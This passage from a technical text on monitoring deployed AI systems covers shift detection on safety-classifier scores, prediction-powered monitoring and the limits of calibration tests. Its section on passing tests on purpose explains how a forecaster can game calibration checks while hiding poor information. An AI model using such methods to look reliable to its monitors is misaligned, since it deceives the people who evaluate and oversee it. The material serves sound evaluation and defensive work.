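If no outcomes arrive, an analyst can still test whether a system's scores have changed. The usual method is to collect a reference sample of scores from a period when the system worked well, then find where each new score s falls in the reference distribution F_ref by computing u = F_ref(s). This is the probability integral transform again, but F_ref describes earlier scores, whereas the F in an ordinary PIT value is the system's forecast of the outcome. If the values of u are uniform, the new scores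 are distributed like the old ones, whether or not either set was accurate.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this approach on four classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe. Two were small models with 86 million parameters, and two were language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). The study came out in June 2026, and the figures here are from a later corrected version.

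Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm if the gap between the two sets of scores exceeded a threshold set on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

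All 800 test streams eventually caused an alarm. Leong counted a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and a paired stream without a change caused no alarm. 694 cases (86.8%) met both conditions. The other 106 were therefore false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Paraphrased requests took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the large ones.

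The study also tried a betting method, with 500 scores of harmless prompts as its reference sample. A two-sided p-value p records how far a new score lies in either tail of that sample, and the bet pays

$$0.3\,p^{-0.7}$$

A typical score, with p = 0.5, multiplies the stake by 0.49, while a score with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. A new bet starts with every prompt, the 50 most recent bets run at the same time, and an alarm sounds if any of them reaches 1,000 times its starting stake. With 500 reference scores, one score can multiply a stake by at most about 14, so an alarm takes at least three prompts.

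The betting method raised a false alarm on at most 1% of unchanged streams for every classifier, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the sliding-window test. The comparison somewhat favours betting, because the unchanged streams were drawn at random from the betting method's own 500 reference scores. Leong presents the low rate as a measurement rather than a guarantee, because the proof of the usual guarantee doesn't cover repeated use of one reference sample.

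The betting method's low false-alarm rate came with weaker detection on some classifiers. It detected every change in the small classifiers' scores but only 57% to 77% of changes in the large classifiers' scores, which vary more for harmless prompts. When the share of prompts from the new source rose gradually to 20%, the betting method detected 13% of the changes for Llama Guard, while the sliding-window test detected 97%.

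Ordinary variety in traffic also raised the sliding-window test's false-alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that included computer code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on similar traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

These alarms show that the scores changed but, as Leong points out, not that any classifier became less accurate. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have caused an alarm in every stream.

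### Why unchanged scores are not reassuring

A test on scores alone also can't check whether confidence follows difficulty. In the running example, one classifier's confidence does follow difficulty. It gives 95% confidence in easy blocks and 65% in hard ones, and is right that often. If its reference sample comes from an easy block, its lower scores in the first hard block will cause an alarm. The other classifier gives 80% regardless of difficulty, so its scores never change and never cause an alarm.

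Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, tracked an image classifier's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the possible labels. Their tests raised alarms when clean photographs were replaced by blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. Corrupted images are harder to recognise, so a classifier ought to be less confident about them. The alarm is a useful warning about the camera, but it isn't evidence that the classifier's confidence is wrong. Checking whether confidence fell by the right amount requires outcomes, meaning records of whether the classifier's labels were correct.

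The opposite case is more dangerous. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents text. They added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, while average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Of the wrong answers, 72% had confidence above 80%. A sensitive test would notice the small fall in confidence but give no hint of how much accuracy had been lost. (The paper describes the noise as a rotation of about one degree. By its own formula, noise large enough to cause the collapse rotates an embedding by about 40 degrees, so ordinary updates may do much less damage.)

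A fixed model's accuracy can also change while its scores stay the same, if the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such changes in two kinds of risk decision, and all of its label-free measures stayed at exactly zero. A better label-free statistic wouldn't help, because the inputs and scores are the same as before.

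Researchers have tried to make label-free alarms more relevant to accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises methods that raise alarms about harmless changes and instead looks for disagreement between models. This should reduce unnecessary alarms, but the method will miss errors that the models share.

### When new data contaminate the reference sample

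PITMonitor and similar methods compare new values with a reference sample of old ones, then add every new value to that sample. The evidence of a change therefore fades as values from the changed system accumulate there.

Suppose a sample starts with 500 reference scores and, after a change, every new score added to it is higher than all 500. After 100 new scores, the average new score is at about the 92nd percentile of the enlarged sample. It falls to the 75th after 500 and the 60th after 2,000. That is close to the 50th percentile expected when nothing has changed, so an alarm that hasn't sounded by then may never sound.

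*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference sample fixed, which brings back the shared error described earlier for percentiles from a small sample. It corrects for this by subtracting a margin of error from each bet's payoff. With 500 reference scores the margin is about 0.055, so the bets make money only if the change moves the average percentile by more than 5.5 points. With 100 scores the threshold is about 12 points. In the paper's image experiments, the fixed sample worked better than a growing one once it had at least 500 scores.

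Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found that no margin is needed, because the effect of reusing the sample can be calculated exactly. With n reference scores there are n + 1 slots into which a new score can fall. If nothing has changed, the probability that score number t falls in slot j is

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that slot. With three reference scores, each of the four slots has a probability of 1/4 at first. If the first new score lands in the top slot, the probability of that slot rises to 2/5 and the others fall to 1/5, because the hit suggests that the reference sample happened to leave a wide gap at the top. Bets priced with these probabilities are fair.

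The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect the corruption in 80% of trials. Each method used an image classifier's entropy as the score.

| Reference images | Exact probabilities | Growing reference | Fixed reference with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

All three methods in the table test for scores that move up or down. When scores spread out symmetrically instead, such tests detected almost none of the changes in 1,000 observations, while a version using the folded value |2u − 1| detected nearly all of them.

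A small reference sample also limits the chance of detecting a change, no matter how long monitoring continues. Kuang and Xia prove that with 20 normally distributed reference scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, no test that controls false alarms for every possible distribution can have more than about a 72% chance of ever detecting the change. New data improve the estimate of the current score distribution but not of the earlier one.

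Liu and colleagues reserve part of the stake for a new start at every step, much as PITMonitor does, to catch late changes. With 1,000 reference images and corruption starting after 8,000 clean images, their method detected the corruption after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues.

A fixed reference sample eventually goes out of date because users and topics change for harmless reasons. Leong recommends a rolling sample for long deployments, but that reintroduces contamination. A reasonable compromise is to replace the sample only after people have checked some outcomes from the newer period.

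### A few true labels and many from a model

When people can label only a few cases, another AI model can label the rest, but its mistakes can look like changes in the system under test. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time throughout, and the labelling model judges 5% of answers wrongly in some weeks and 20% in others. Apparent accuracy then moves between 77% and 68%. Labelling mistakes can also hide part of a real change. If the labelling model overlooks half of the classifier's mistakes in hard blocks, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 65% looks like a fall to 82.5%.

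Prediction-powered monitoring uses true labels to measure and subtract the labelling model's error. Suppose n cases have labels from both a person and the model, and N others have only the model's. Write ℓ for the loss according to the true label (for example, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one) and ℓ̃ for the loss according to the model's label. The estimated average loss is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i\bigr)$$

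Suppose the labelling model finds mistakes in 12% of 900 claims. In another 100 claims, a clerk finds 20 mistakes and the model finds 13. The estimated mistake rate is 12% + (20% − 13%) = 19%. This estimate is right on average, however poor the model is, provided the clerk's cases are a random sample. If they aren't, each correction needs the same weighting by chance of review as before.

A better labelling model makes the combined estimate more precise. The clerk's labels alone give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. If the model and the clerk disagree on nine of the 100 claims, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the clerk alone would have to label about 165 claims to match it. If they disagree on only two, one in each direction, the clerk would have to label about 430.

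In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this estimate into a continuous test. Their monitor raises an alarm when the average loss since deployment is clearly above its original level plus a tolerance. At each step, it received one case with its true label and 15 without. The table shows roughly when each monitor raised an alarm in two experiments.

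| | Noisy images | Harder questions for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeds the tolerance | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm with both kinds of label | 760 | 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | 800 | 530 |

A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm in the image experiment. In the second experiment, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 with a small labelling model to step 450 with GPT-4.1, a modest improvement over using true labels alone. These experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm.

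Average loss, like accuracy, doesn't show whether confidence follows difficulty. To test that, an operator can apply the same formula to the difference between outcome and stated confidence in each block. Every block then needs some true labels, because a correction learned in easy blocks may be wrong in hard ones. If the clerk labels five of the 50 claims in a block, and the labelling model disagrees with the clerk on 9% of claims, the standard error for that block is about 14 points, compared with 18 for the clerk's labels alone. A standard error of 14 points is nearly as large as the 15-point error of the classifier that always gives 80%, so the operator would have to combine evidence from many blocks.

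## Errors that leave PIT values uniform and independent

Suppose that every outcome arrives on time and a system's PIT values pass tests of both uniformity and independence. It is tempting to conclude that nobody could improve the forecasts:

1. If every forecast is ideal given information that includes all earlier outcomes, the PIT values are independent and uniform.
2. This system's PIT values are independent and uniform.
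3. Therefore every forecast this system makes is ideal.

The first premise is the theorem that Diebold and colleagues proved. The second is too strong, because passing a test means only that the data contain no clear sign of a fault. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because some poor forecasts also produce independent uniform values, just as many sick people have a normal temperature.

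Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, rejects the name "complete calibration", which some economists use for the combination of uniformity and independence. Depending on the situation, the combination may guarantee good forecasts, merely be compatible with them, or be irrelevant.

### Easy and hard cases in random order

In the two-volatility example, the demand forecaster issued the same mixture every day, and its folded PIT values had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.25 because ordinary and unsettled days came in blocks of 50. Suppose instead that a fair coin toss decides whether each day is ordinary or unsettled. Every outcome is then an independent draw from the forecaster's stated mixture, so the PIT values and the folded PIT values are both uniform and independent. No test on them, at any lag, will reject more often than its false-alarm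 rate.

The forecasts are no better than before. This forecaster's log score is still 0.19 per day worse than that of a forecaster who knows which kind of day it is, because each day's loss depends on that day's forecast and true distribution, not on the order of the days.

In most real streams, the order of the days is somewhere between blocks of one kind and a random sequence. If each day has probability s of being the same kind as the day before, the lag-one autocorrelation of the folded values is 0.261 × (2s − 1). The last column shows roughly how many cases a lag-one test needs for an 80% chance of rejecting independence at the 5% level.

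| Chance that the next day is of the same kind | Lag-one autocorrelation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.25 | 130 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 460 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 2,900 |
| 55% | 0.03 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0% (strict alternation) | −0.26 | 120 |

Tests of independence therefore detect neglected difficulty only when it persists or follows some other pattern in time. It may well do so in weather or financial markets. This is much less likely for an insurer's classifier if the claims come from unrelated customers, since one blurred scan does little to predict whether the next will be blurred.

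A pattern in time can also be too intricate for the usual tests to detect. In an artificial example, Tsyplakov takes each outcome's PIT value under the long-run distribution, multiplies it by a large whole number K, and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The mean of the next outcome depends on the result. With K = 1,000, a PIT value of 0.69146 becomes 0.46, so the next mean depends only on the digits from the fourth decimal place onwards. The correlation between the PIT value and the result is 1/K.

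A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution has dependent PIT values here, but Tsyplakov considers the failure of the standard tests so predictable that the paper doesn't run them. If the rule accounts for 90% of the variance, a forecaster who knows it gives a typical outcome about 3.2 times as much density as the long-run distribution does.

### The unfocused forecaster

The forecaster in the shuffled stream lacks information but uses what it has correctly. Gneiting and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster that knows the true distribution but reports a distorted version of it.

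Suppose the true distribution of electricity demand each day is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 MW around a mean that the forecaster knows. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin and issues an even mixture of the correct curve and a copy of it, shifted up by 20 MW for heads or down by 20 MW for tails. The histogram of PIT values is flat even though every forecast is wrong.

| Share of PIT values | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
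|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 32.6% | 25.8% | 20.0% | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Tails | 7.4% | 14.2% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| All days | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

To see why the errors cancel exactly, take an outcome z standard deviations above the true mean on a heads day. Its PIT value is

$$u = \tfrac12\bigl[\Phi(z) + \Phi(z-1)\bigr]$$

On a tails day, an outcome one standard deviation lower, at z − 1, has the same PIT value, because the two terms simply change places. With φ for the density of a standard bell curve, the heights of the histogram at u (true density divided by forecast density) are

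$$\text{heads: } \frac{2\,\varphi(z)}{\varphi(z)+\varphi(z-1)}, \qquad \text{tails: } \frac{2\,\varphi(z-1)}{\varphi(z)+\varphi(z-1)}$$

They add up to 2, so their average is 1 at every u. The PIT values are also independent, even if demand is strongly autocorrelated, because each depends only on that day's coin and surprise.

The errors make a grid operator who uses these forecasts buy more power than necessary. Suppose the operator buys enough each day to meet the forecast's 95th percentile. It buys 47 MW more than the true mean on heads days and runs short 1% of the time, and it buys 27 MW more on tails days and runs short 9% of the time. Overall it runs short on 5% of days, as planned, but with a correct forecast it could have kept to that rate by buying 33 MW above the true mean every day instead of an average of 37 MW.

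In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 cases, the unfocused forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.1% of outcomes but were 12% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

Errors can escape notice even when they cancel only approximately. The same simulation included a forecaster proposed by the meteorologist Hamill. This forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student puts the centre half a standard deviation too high, another puts it half a standard deviation too low, and the third overstates the spread by 30%. The distribution of the combined PIT values differs from uniformity by at most 0.0032. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 180,000 cases before its critical value fell to that level.

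Comparing the average forecast distribution with the overall distribution of outcomes detects the unfocused forecaster. In the simulation, its average forecast had a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes had a variance of 2. But a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution passes this check, and Gneiting and Resin construct other faulty forecasts that pass both this check and the test of uniformity.

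### When uniform and independent values are enough

The conclusion does follow if the forecaster uses only earlier outcomes of the same series. Tsyplakov proves this for continuous forecasts, and Gneiting and Resin use the randomised PIT to extend the proof to discontinuous ones.

The proof takes the forecasts in order. The first forecast has no earlier outcomes to depend on, so it is a fixed distribution, and its PIT value is uniform only if that distribution is the true one. If the distribution is continuous and increasing, the first PIT value determines the first outcome. The second forecast depends only on that outcome, so the first PIT value determines it too. Independence means that the second PIT value is uniform whatever the first one was, so the second forecast must be right after every possible first outcome. The same reasoning applies to each later forecast.

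This establishes only that the forecasts are ideal given earlier outcomes. The forecaster in the shuffled stream meets the condition because it uses no inputs. The theorem correctly implies that nobody could do better from past demand alone, but someone with a weather report could.

The proof fails if the forecaster uses any other input, such as the unfocused forecaster's coin. The earlier PIT values don't reveal how the coin fell, so they don't reveal the forecast either. The next PIT value is then uniform only on average over heads and tails, and errors in the two kinds of forecast can cancel. Gneiting and Resin point out that this can happen even if the additional input is worthless.

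Most AI systems fall outside the theorem for this reason. The insurer's classifier reads claims and scans, a monitor reads an agent's actions, and a demand forecaster usually uses weather data. A language model that samples its answers at random also has something like the coin. The theorem mainly covers pure time-series models, such as a GARCH model that forecasts each return from earlier returns.

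### Sharpness and proper scores

Two forecasters of the shuffled demand stream can have equally good PIT records even if only one knows which kind of day it is. Strähl and Ziegel give a similar example in which the variance of each outcome is random. One forecaster knows the variance and forecasts a normal distribution, while the other knows only how the variance is distributed and forecasts a t-distribution. Both forecasts are ideal given what each forecaster knows, and neither fails a test of uniformity or independence.

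Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing the sharpest calibrated forecaster. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. This rule works well in their example with a moving centre, where the informed forecaster's intervals are clearly narrower. For the shuffled demand stream, which forecaster is sharpest depends on how the analyst measures sharpness.

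| Average over all days | Same forecast every day | Knows the kind of day |
|---|---|---|
| Width of 50% interval | 21.6 MW | 27.0 MW |
| Width of 90% interval | 76.9 MW | 65.8 MW |
| Variance | 500 MW² | 500 MW² |

The mixture has a tall, narrow peak and long tails, so its 50% interval is narrow and its 90% interval is wide. Gneiting and colleagues prove that a fixed forecast with uniform PIT values has a variance at least as large as the average of the true variances, and that the two are equal only if all the true means are the same. The variances are equal here because the true means are the same.

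A proper scoring rule avoids the choice of measure by assigning each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. A forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true distribution. The Brier score is proper. If an event has an 80% chance, stating 80% gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while stating 60% or 100% gives 0.20. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. For the same event, its expected value is 0.32 for a stated 80% but 0.20 for a stated 100%, so a forecaster gets a lower expected penalty by exaggerating.

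On the shuffled stream, the informed forecaster's log score is higher by 0.19 per day (higher is better). About 50 days would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, but no number of days would be enough for a test on the PIT values.

A decomposition that Strähl and Ziegel review explains why. For any proper score,

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration}$$

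Uncertainty is the penalty for always issuing the long-run distribution, and is the same for every forecaster. Resolution measures how much the distribution of outcomes differs between cases that received different forecasts. Miscalibration measures how far those distributions are from the forecasts. A forecaster that never changes its forecast has no resolution, and if it issues the true long-run distribution, it has no miscalibration. The informed forecaster also has no miscalibration, but its resolution is 0.19. The unfocused forecaster is miscalibrated in this sense, although its PIT histogram is flat.

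If one forecaster makes ideal use of everything that either forecaster knows, it has the better expected score under every proper rule. When each knows something that the other doesn't, proper rules can disagree about which is better, so the operator should choose a rule that suits the decisions that depend on the forecasts.

Scores and calibration checks can also rank forecasters differently on real data. In an earlier version of the paper, *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner* (2014), Tsyplakov compared forecasts of daily returns on the Russian RTS share index from 1995 to 2013. One method fitted a t-distribution to the latest 200 returns, and another was a GARCH model with a t-distribution. The first method passed a test of whether its spread was right on average, while the GARCH model failed because its distributions were too wide. Yet the GARCH model had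 the better log score (−2.148 against −2.217), giving about 7% more density to a typical outcome.

A comparison, however, needs a second forecaster for the same cases. Tsyplakov advises anyone examining a forecast to build the best rival forecast they can, or find one.

### Faults that leave too little evidence

The tests could not detect the errors described so far, even with unlimited data. Other errors do make the PIT values depart from uniformity or independence, but too slightly to detect in a record of ordinary length.

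**Brief shifts.** Suppose the demand forecaster is correct all year except for 20 consecutive days, when the true standard deviation is three times the stated one. Over those 20 days, the largest gap between the folded PIT values and uniformity would be about 0.48, well above the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit of 0.29. Over the whole year, the gap would be about 0.03, below the limit of 0.071, and the lag-one autocorrelation of the folded values would be about 0.05, only one standard error from zero. An analyst who tests every 20-day window would be more likely to find the shift, but would need stricter limits to account for the multiple tests.

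Suppose a classifier states 80% confidence for every claim and is right 80% of the time, except on a small group of claims that makes up 2% of the stream, where it is right only half the time. If those claims arrive at random, the outcomes are independent. Overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, which would take about 35,000 claims to detect. Testing the group separately would take fewer than 20 of its claims, or less than 1,000 claims in all. If the classifier is right on 80.6% of the other claims, the two errors cancel, and no amount of pooled data will reveal them.

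Errors in the probability of rare extremes barely change the distribution of PIT values. If demand exceeds the forecast's 99.9th percentile on three days in 1,000 instead of one, the cumulative distribution changes by at most 0.002. The critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't fall that low until there are about 460,000 cases. Counting the exceedances directly takes far fewer cases, but an 80% chance of detecting the error still requires about 3,000 daily forecasts, or eight years. However, a single outcome that the forecast treated as practically impossible can be enough for the Anderson–Darling test to detect a problem.

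A stable fault of any kind also escapes PITMonitor, which looks only for change.

### Passing the tests on purpose

Offsetting errors can be deliberate. Suppose the insurer accepts labels with a stated confidence above 75% and pays the classifier's supplier for each one. Easy and hard claims arrive in random order, and the supplier knows which are which. The supplier can get every label accepted, instead of only half, by stating 80% for all claims rather than an honest 95% for easy ones and 65% for hard ones.

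The ECE is still zero. The randomised PIT values are still uniform, and they are independent because the claims arrive in random order. The supplier's income doubles and the insurer's expected gain halves. The supplier could mix in almost two hard claims for every easy one before average accuracy fell to 75%, where the insurer would gain nothing.

A forecaster can also make an uninformative forecast look responsive. Suppose demand varies around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 20 MW. Each day, the forecaster adds a random number with the same standard deviation to the mean, and widens the stated standard deviation to 28 MW to account for this noise. The forecast now moves every day as if it followed conditions, and the PIT values are still uniform and independent. The noise worsens the log score by 0.35 per day. In one example, Tsyplakov degrades an ideal forecast in the same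 way.

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the events. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the sequence of events. Nature can defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise, but a forecaster who is allowed to choose forecasts at random can still pass the test.

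In a simple strategy, the forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20%, and records how often it has rained after each. If the record for some probability is accurate, the forecaster states that probability. Otherwise there must be two neighbours, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher, and the forecaster chooses between them at random. Rain would improve the record at 50% and dry weather would improve the record at 40%. Since the weather can't depend on the random choice, it can't keep making both records worse. In the long run, the stated probabilities match the frequencies to within about the spacing of the grid.

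Checking more patterns doesn't close this loophole. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result to any countable collection of calibration tests that the forecaster knows in advance. These tests might check the frequency of rain on all days, on Mondays, or on days after a wrong forecast, so they can include checks for dependence over time. But the forecaster needs to learn the outcomes as it goes along, and the guarantee holds only in the long run, so the forecaster may still fail on a short record. No computer could carry out a strategy that passes every test a computer can run.

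This can happen without anyone intending it. An automatic correction that adjusts forecasts only to keep the PIT histogram flat will make a poor forecaster's record look better without giving the forecaster any new information about its cases.

Foster and Hart prefer the Brier score because a forecaster can make its calibration score as small as it likes. If the insurer paid the supplier according to the Brier score, hiding the difference between easy and hard claims would cost the supplier money.

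They also show how to remove a forecaster's calibration error while keeping its ability to sort cases, a procedure they call "calibeating". The basic method replaces each stated probability with how often the event has happened so far when the forecaster stated that probability. Applying this to all the candidates before comparing them prevents a merely well-calibrated forecaster from beating one that sorts cases better but states the wrong probabilities.

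A second forecaster helps here too. Under Strähl and Ziegel's "cross-calibration", a forecaster's PIT values must be uniform whatever its rivals stated. If a rival gives 65% to some of the claims the supplier gives 80%, and the labels for those claims are right 65% of the time, the supplier fails. Strähl and Ziegel warn that the examiner must group cases by the forecaster's own statements as well as its rivals'. Otherwise the unfocused forecaster passes, because its rivals' statements don't depend on how its coin fell.

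The strategy for passing many tests at once also depends on knowing the tests in advance. An operator can therefore keep some tests secret from the supplier, provided it chooses them before looking at the outcomes.

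## Testing confidence against known signs of difficulty

The most useful extra test an operator can run, secret or not, uses a sign of difficulty that is visible before the outcome. The insurer knows each claim's type, length and language, and whether the scan is blurred. It can therefore require PIT values to be uniform within every group of cases that someone could define before the outcome, as well as uniform over the whole stream and independent over time.

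An ideal forecast meets this requirement for any group built from its information set, because its PIT value is independent of everything in that set. A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution generally fails to meet it. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about yes-or-no outcomes in *ProbabilityBench*. Stating the overall frequency for every case is calibrated on average but need not be calibrated within each group. Computer scientists call calibration within groups, the stronger property, multicalibration.

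As before, a failure is the classifier's fault only if the classifier received the information that defines the group.

### Two tests on the shuffled stream

The demand forecaster who issues the same mixture every day passed every test on PIT values when ordinary and unsettled days came in random order. Suppose the operator also has a weather report that shows which days are unsettled.

One test splits the days into ordinary and unsettled groups and checks whether the folded PIT values in each group are uniform. The largest gap between their distribution and a uniform one is about 0.24 in both groups, with too many small values on ordinary days and too many large ones on unsettled days. When each group is tested at the 2.5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit falls to 0.24 at about 37 days per group, or about 75 days in all.

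The other test is a regression of the folded value v on a difficulty measure d:

$$v_t = a + b\,d_t + \text{error}$$

If the PIT values are uniform at every level of difficulty, then a = 0.5 and b = 0. When d is 0 on ordinary days and 1 on unsettled ones, the average folded values calculated earlier, 0.352 and 0.648, give a = 0.352 and b = 0.296. With a year of data, b is about 11 standard errors from zero. The order of the days doesn't matter, because the regression compares each value with that day's weather, not with the previous day's value.

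The test also works with a less reliable sign of difficulty, but it needs more data. The last column shows roughly how many days of data are needed for an 80% chance of rejecting b = 0 at the 5% level.

| How often the weather report is right | Slope b | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 80 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 750 |

For a classifier, the outcome minus the stated probability, y − p, should replace the folded value. With the constant 80% confidence, this difference averages +0.15 on easy claims and −0.15 on hard ones, and about 50 claims are enough for the test.

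The regression needs fewer cases than the group test here, and it can use a continuous measure such as input length without binning it. But a straight line can miss a fault that groups would reveal. For example, if very short and very long claims are both hard, the slope may be zero. As with the tests of independence, it makes sense to use both the raw and the folded values.

### Grouping by stated uncertainty

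If there is no outside sign of difficulty, testers can group forecasts by the system's own stated uncertainty. Valentin recommends sorting forecasts by their stated spread into three to ten bins of equal size and testing each bin separately. Suppose the true standard deviation of demand is always 20 MW, but a forecaster states 14 MW on half the days and 28 MW on the others. Over a year, coverage falls short by at most about 0.04, which is within the one-sided limit of 0.064. On the days with narrow forecasts, the shortfall is 0.17, which exceeds the half-year limit of about 0.10. The 90% interval contains 75% of outcomes on those days and 98% on the rest. Valentin considers this the worst kind of failure for safety, because the forecasts are least reliable when their stated uncertainty is lowest.

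Grouping this way cannot work if a system always states the same uncertainty, because every case lands in one bin. This is why it fails to detect the mixture forecaster and the 80% classifier. Some current language models also state nearly the same confidence every time. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% were correct. This is enough to show that the model was overconfident, but the other five answers are far too few to show whether its confidence followed difficulty.

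Confidence can also vary without indicating whether an answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to tell authors' ages from their writing. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average confidence was 68%, 62% and 88% respectively, so stated confidence would be a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

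### How many groups to test

Each added group creates another chance of a false alarm, so the analyst has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the groups. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, this correction only roughly doubles the number of cases needed in each group when going from one group to 50. The larger problem is that each group contains only a fraction of the stream.

Reporting the worst group without such a correction is misleading. Dai and colleagues could check this because they wrote the rules that generate their cases, so they knew the exact probability of every outcome. They divided simulated loan and peer-review cases into about 50 overlapping groups, split each group into cells by stated probability, and took the largest error, weighting each cell by its share of all cases. Even the true probabilities showed a positive error at every sample size, although their real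 error is zero. An operator can find a suitable limit for the largest error by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and recording the largest error in each simulation.

A sensible first step is to test a few groups that matter to the system's users, such as claim types that go to different specialists. To search more widely, the operator can look for a badly calibrated group in one half of the record and test only that group on the other half.

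### Difficulty measures that contain the outcome

The difficulty groups must not depend on whether the classifier being tested was right, and this rule is easy to break. Suppose eight classifiers are each right on 80% of questions, independently of one another, and all questions are equally hard. An analyst labels a question "easy" if at most one classifier got it wrong, and "hard" otherwise. About half the questions count as easy. Each classifier is right on 92% of the "easy" questions and 68% of the "hard" ones, so a constant confidence of 80% looks badly wrong even though it is exactly right. This happens because each classifier's own mistakes helped decide which questions counted as hard.

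Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the model under test when they count how many models failed. In the example, accuracy would then be 80% in both groups. However, leaving one model out doesn't help when the outcome is uncertain. If eight good forecasters all give rain an 80% chance and it stays dry, all eight are wrong, and the operator could infer any one forecaster's error from the other seven. For forecasts of real events, the operator should use a sign of difficulty available beforehand, such as how much the other forecasts disagree.

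One such measure is how often a model's answers disagree when a problem is reworded. Bao and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems in seven ways that kept the meaning, and found that the rank correlation between this inconsistency and the share of other models that failed was 0.53 on one set of problems and 0.56 on another. The average entropy of the model's word-by-word probabilities, a more common measure of uncertainty, had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.26. The share of models that fail a problem is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since its correlations with human difficulty ratings were only 0.35 and 0.54.

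It works less well to ask the model how hard a case is. In *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), 20 models answered 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and their confidence fell as their difficulty ratings rose. But each model gave its answer, confidence and rating in a single reply, so it may have made the confidence and rating agree. *Wrong and More Confident* collected its ratings in separate calls, and those ratings barely tracked success.

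### LifeEval

The cleanest test of whether confidence follows difficulty uses questions for which the true probability of a correct answer is known. Michael and colleagues built such a test, LifeEval, from 808 questions about lifespan. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

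US Social Security life tables supply the answer. If S_i is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the given age survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person of age i dies at that age, then a guess of k with an allowed error of r years is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

The difficulty of a question is one minus the highest value of p that any guess could achieve. It depends only on the life tables, so neither the model's answer nor luck affects it. The question also states the allowed error, which is what makes it hard, so a model that ignores the allowed error is misusing information it has.

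Michael and colleagues tested 11 models. For each one, they regressed overconfidence (stated confidence minus true probability) on difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
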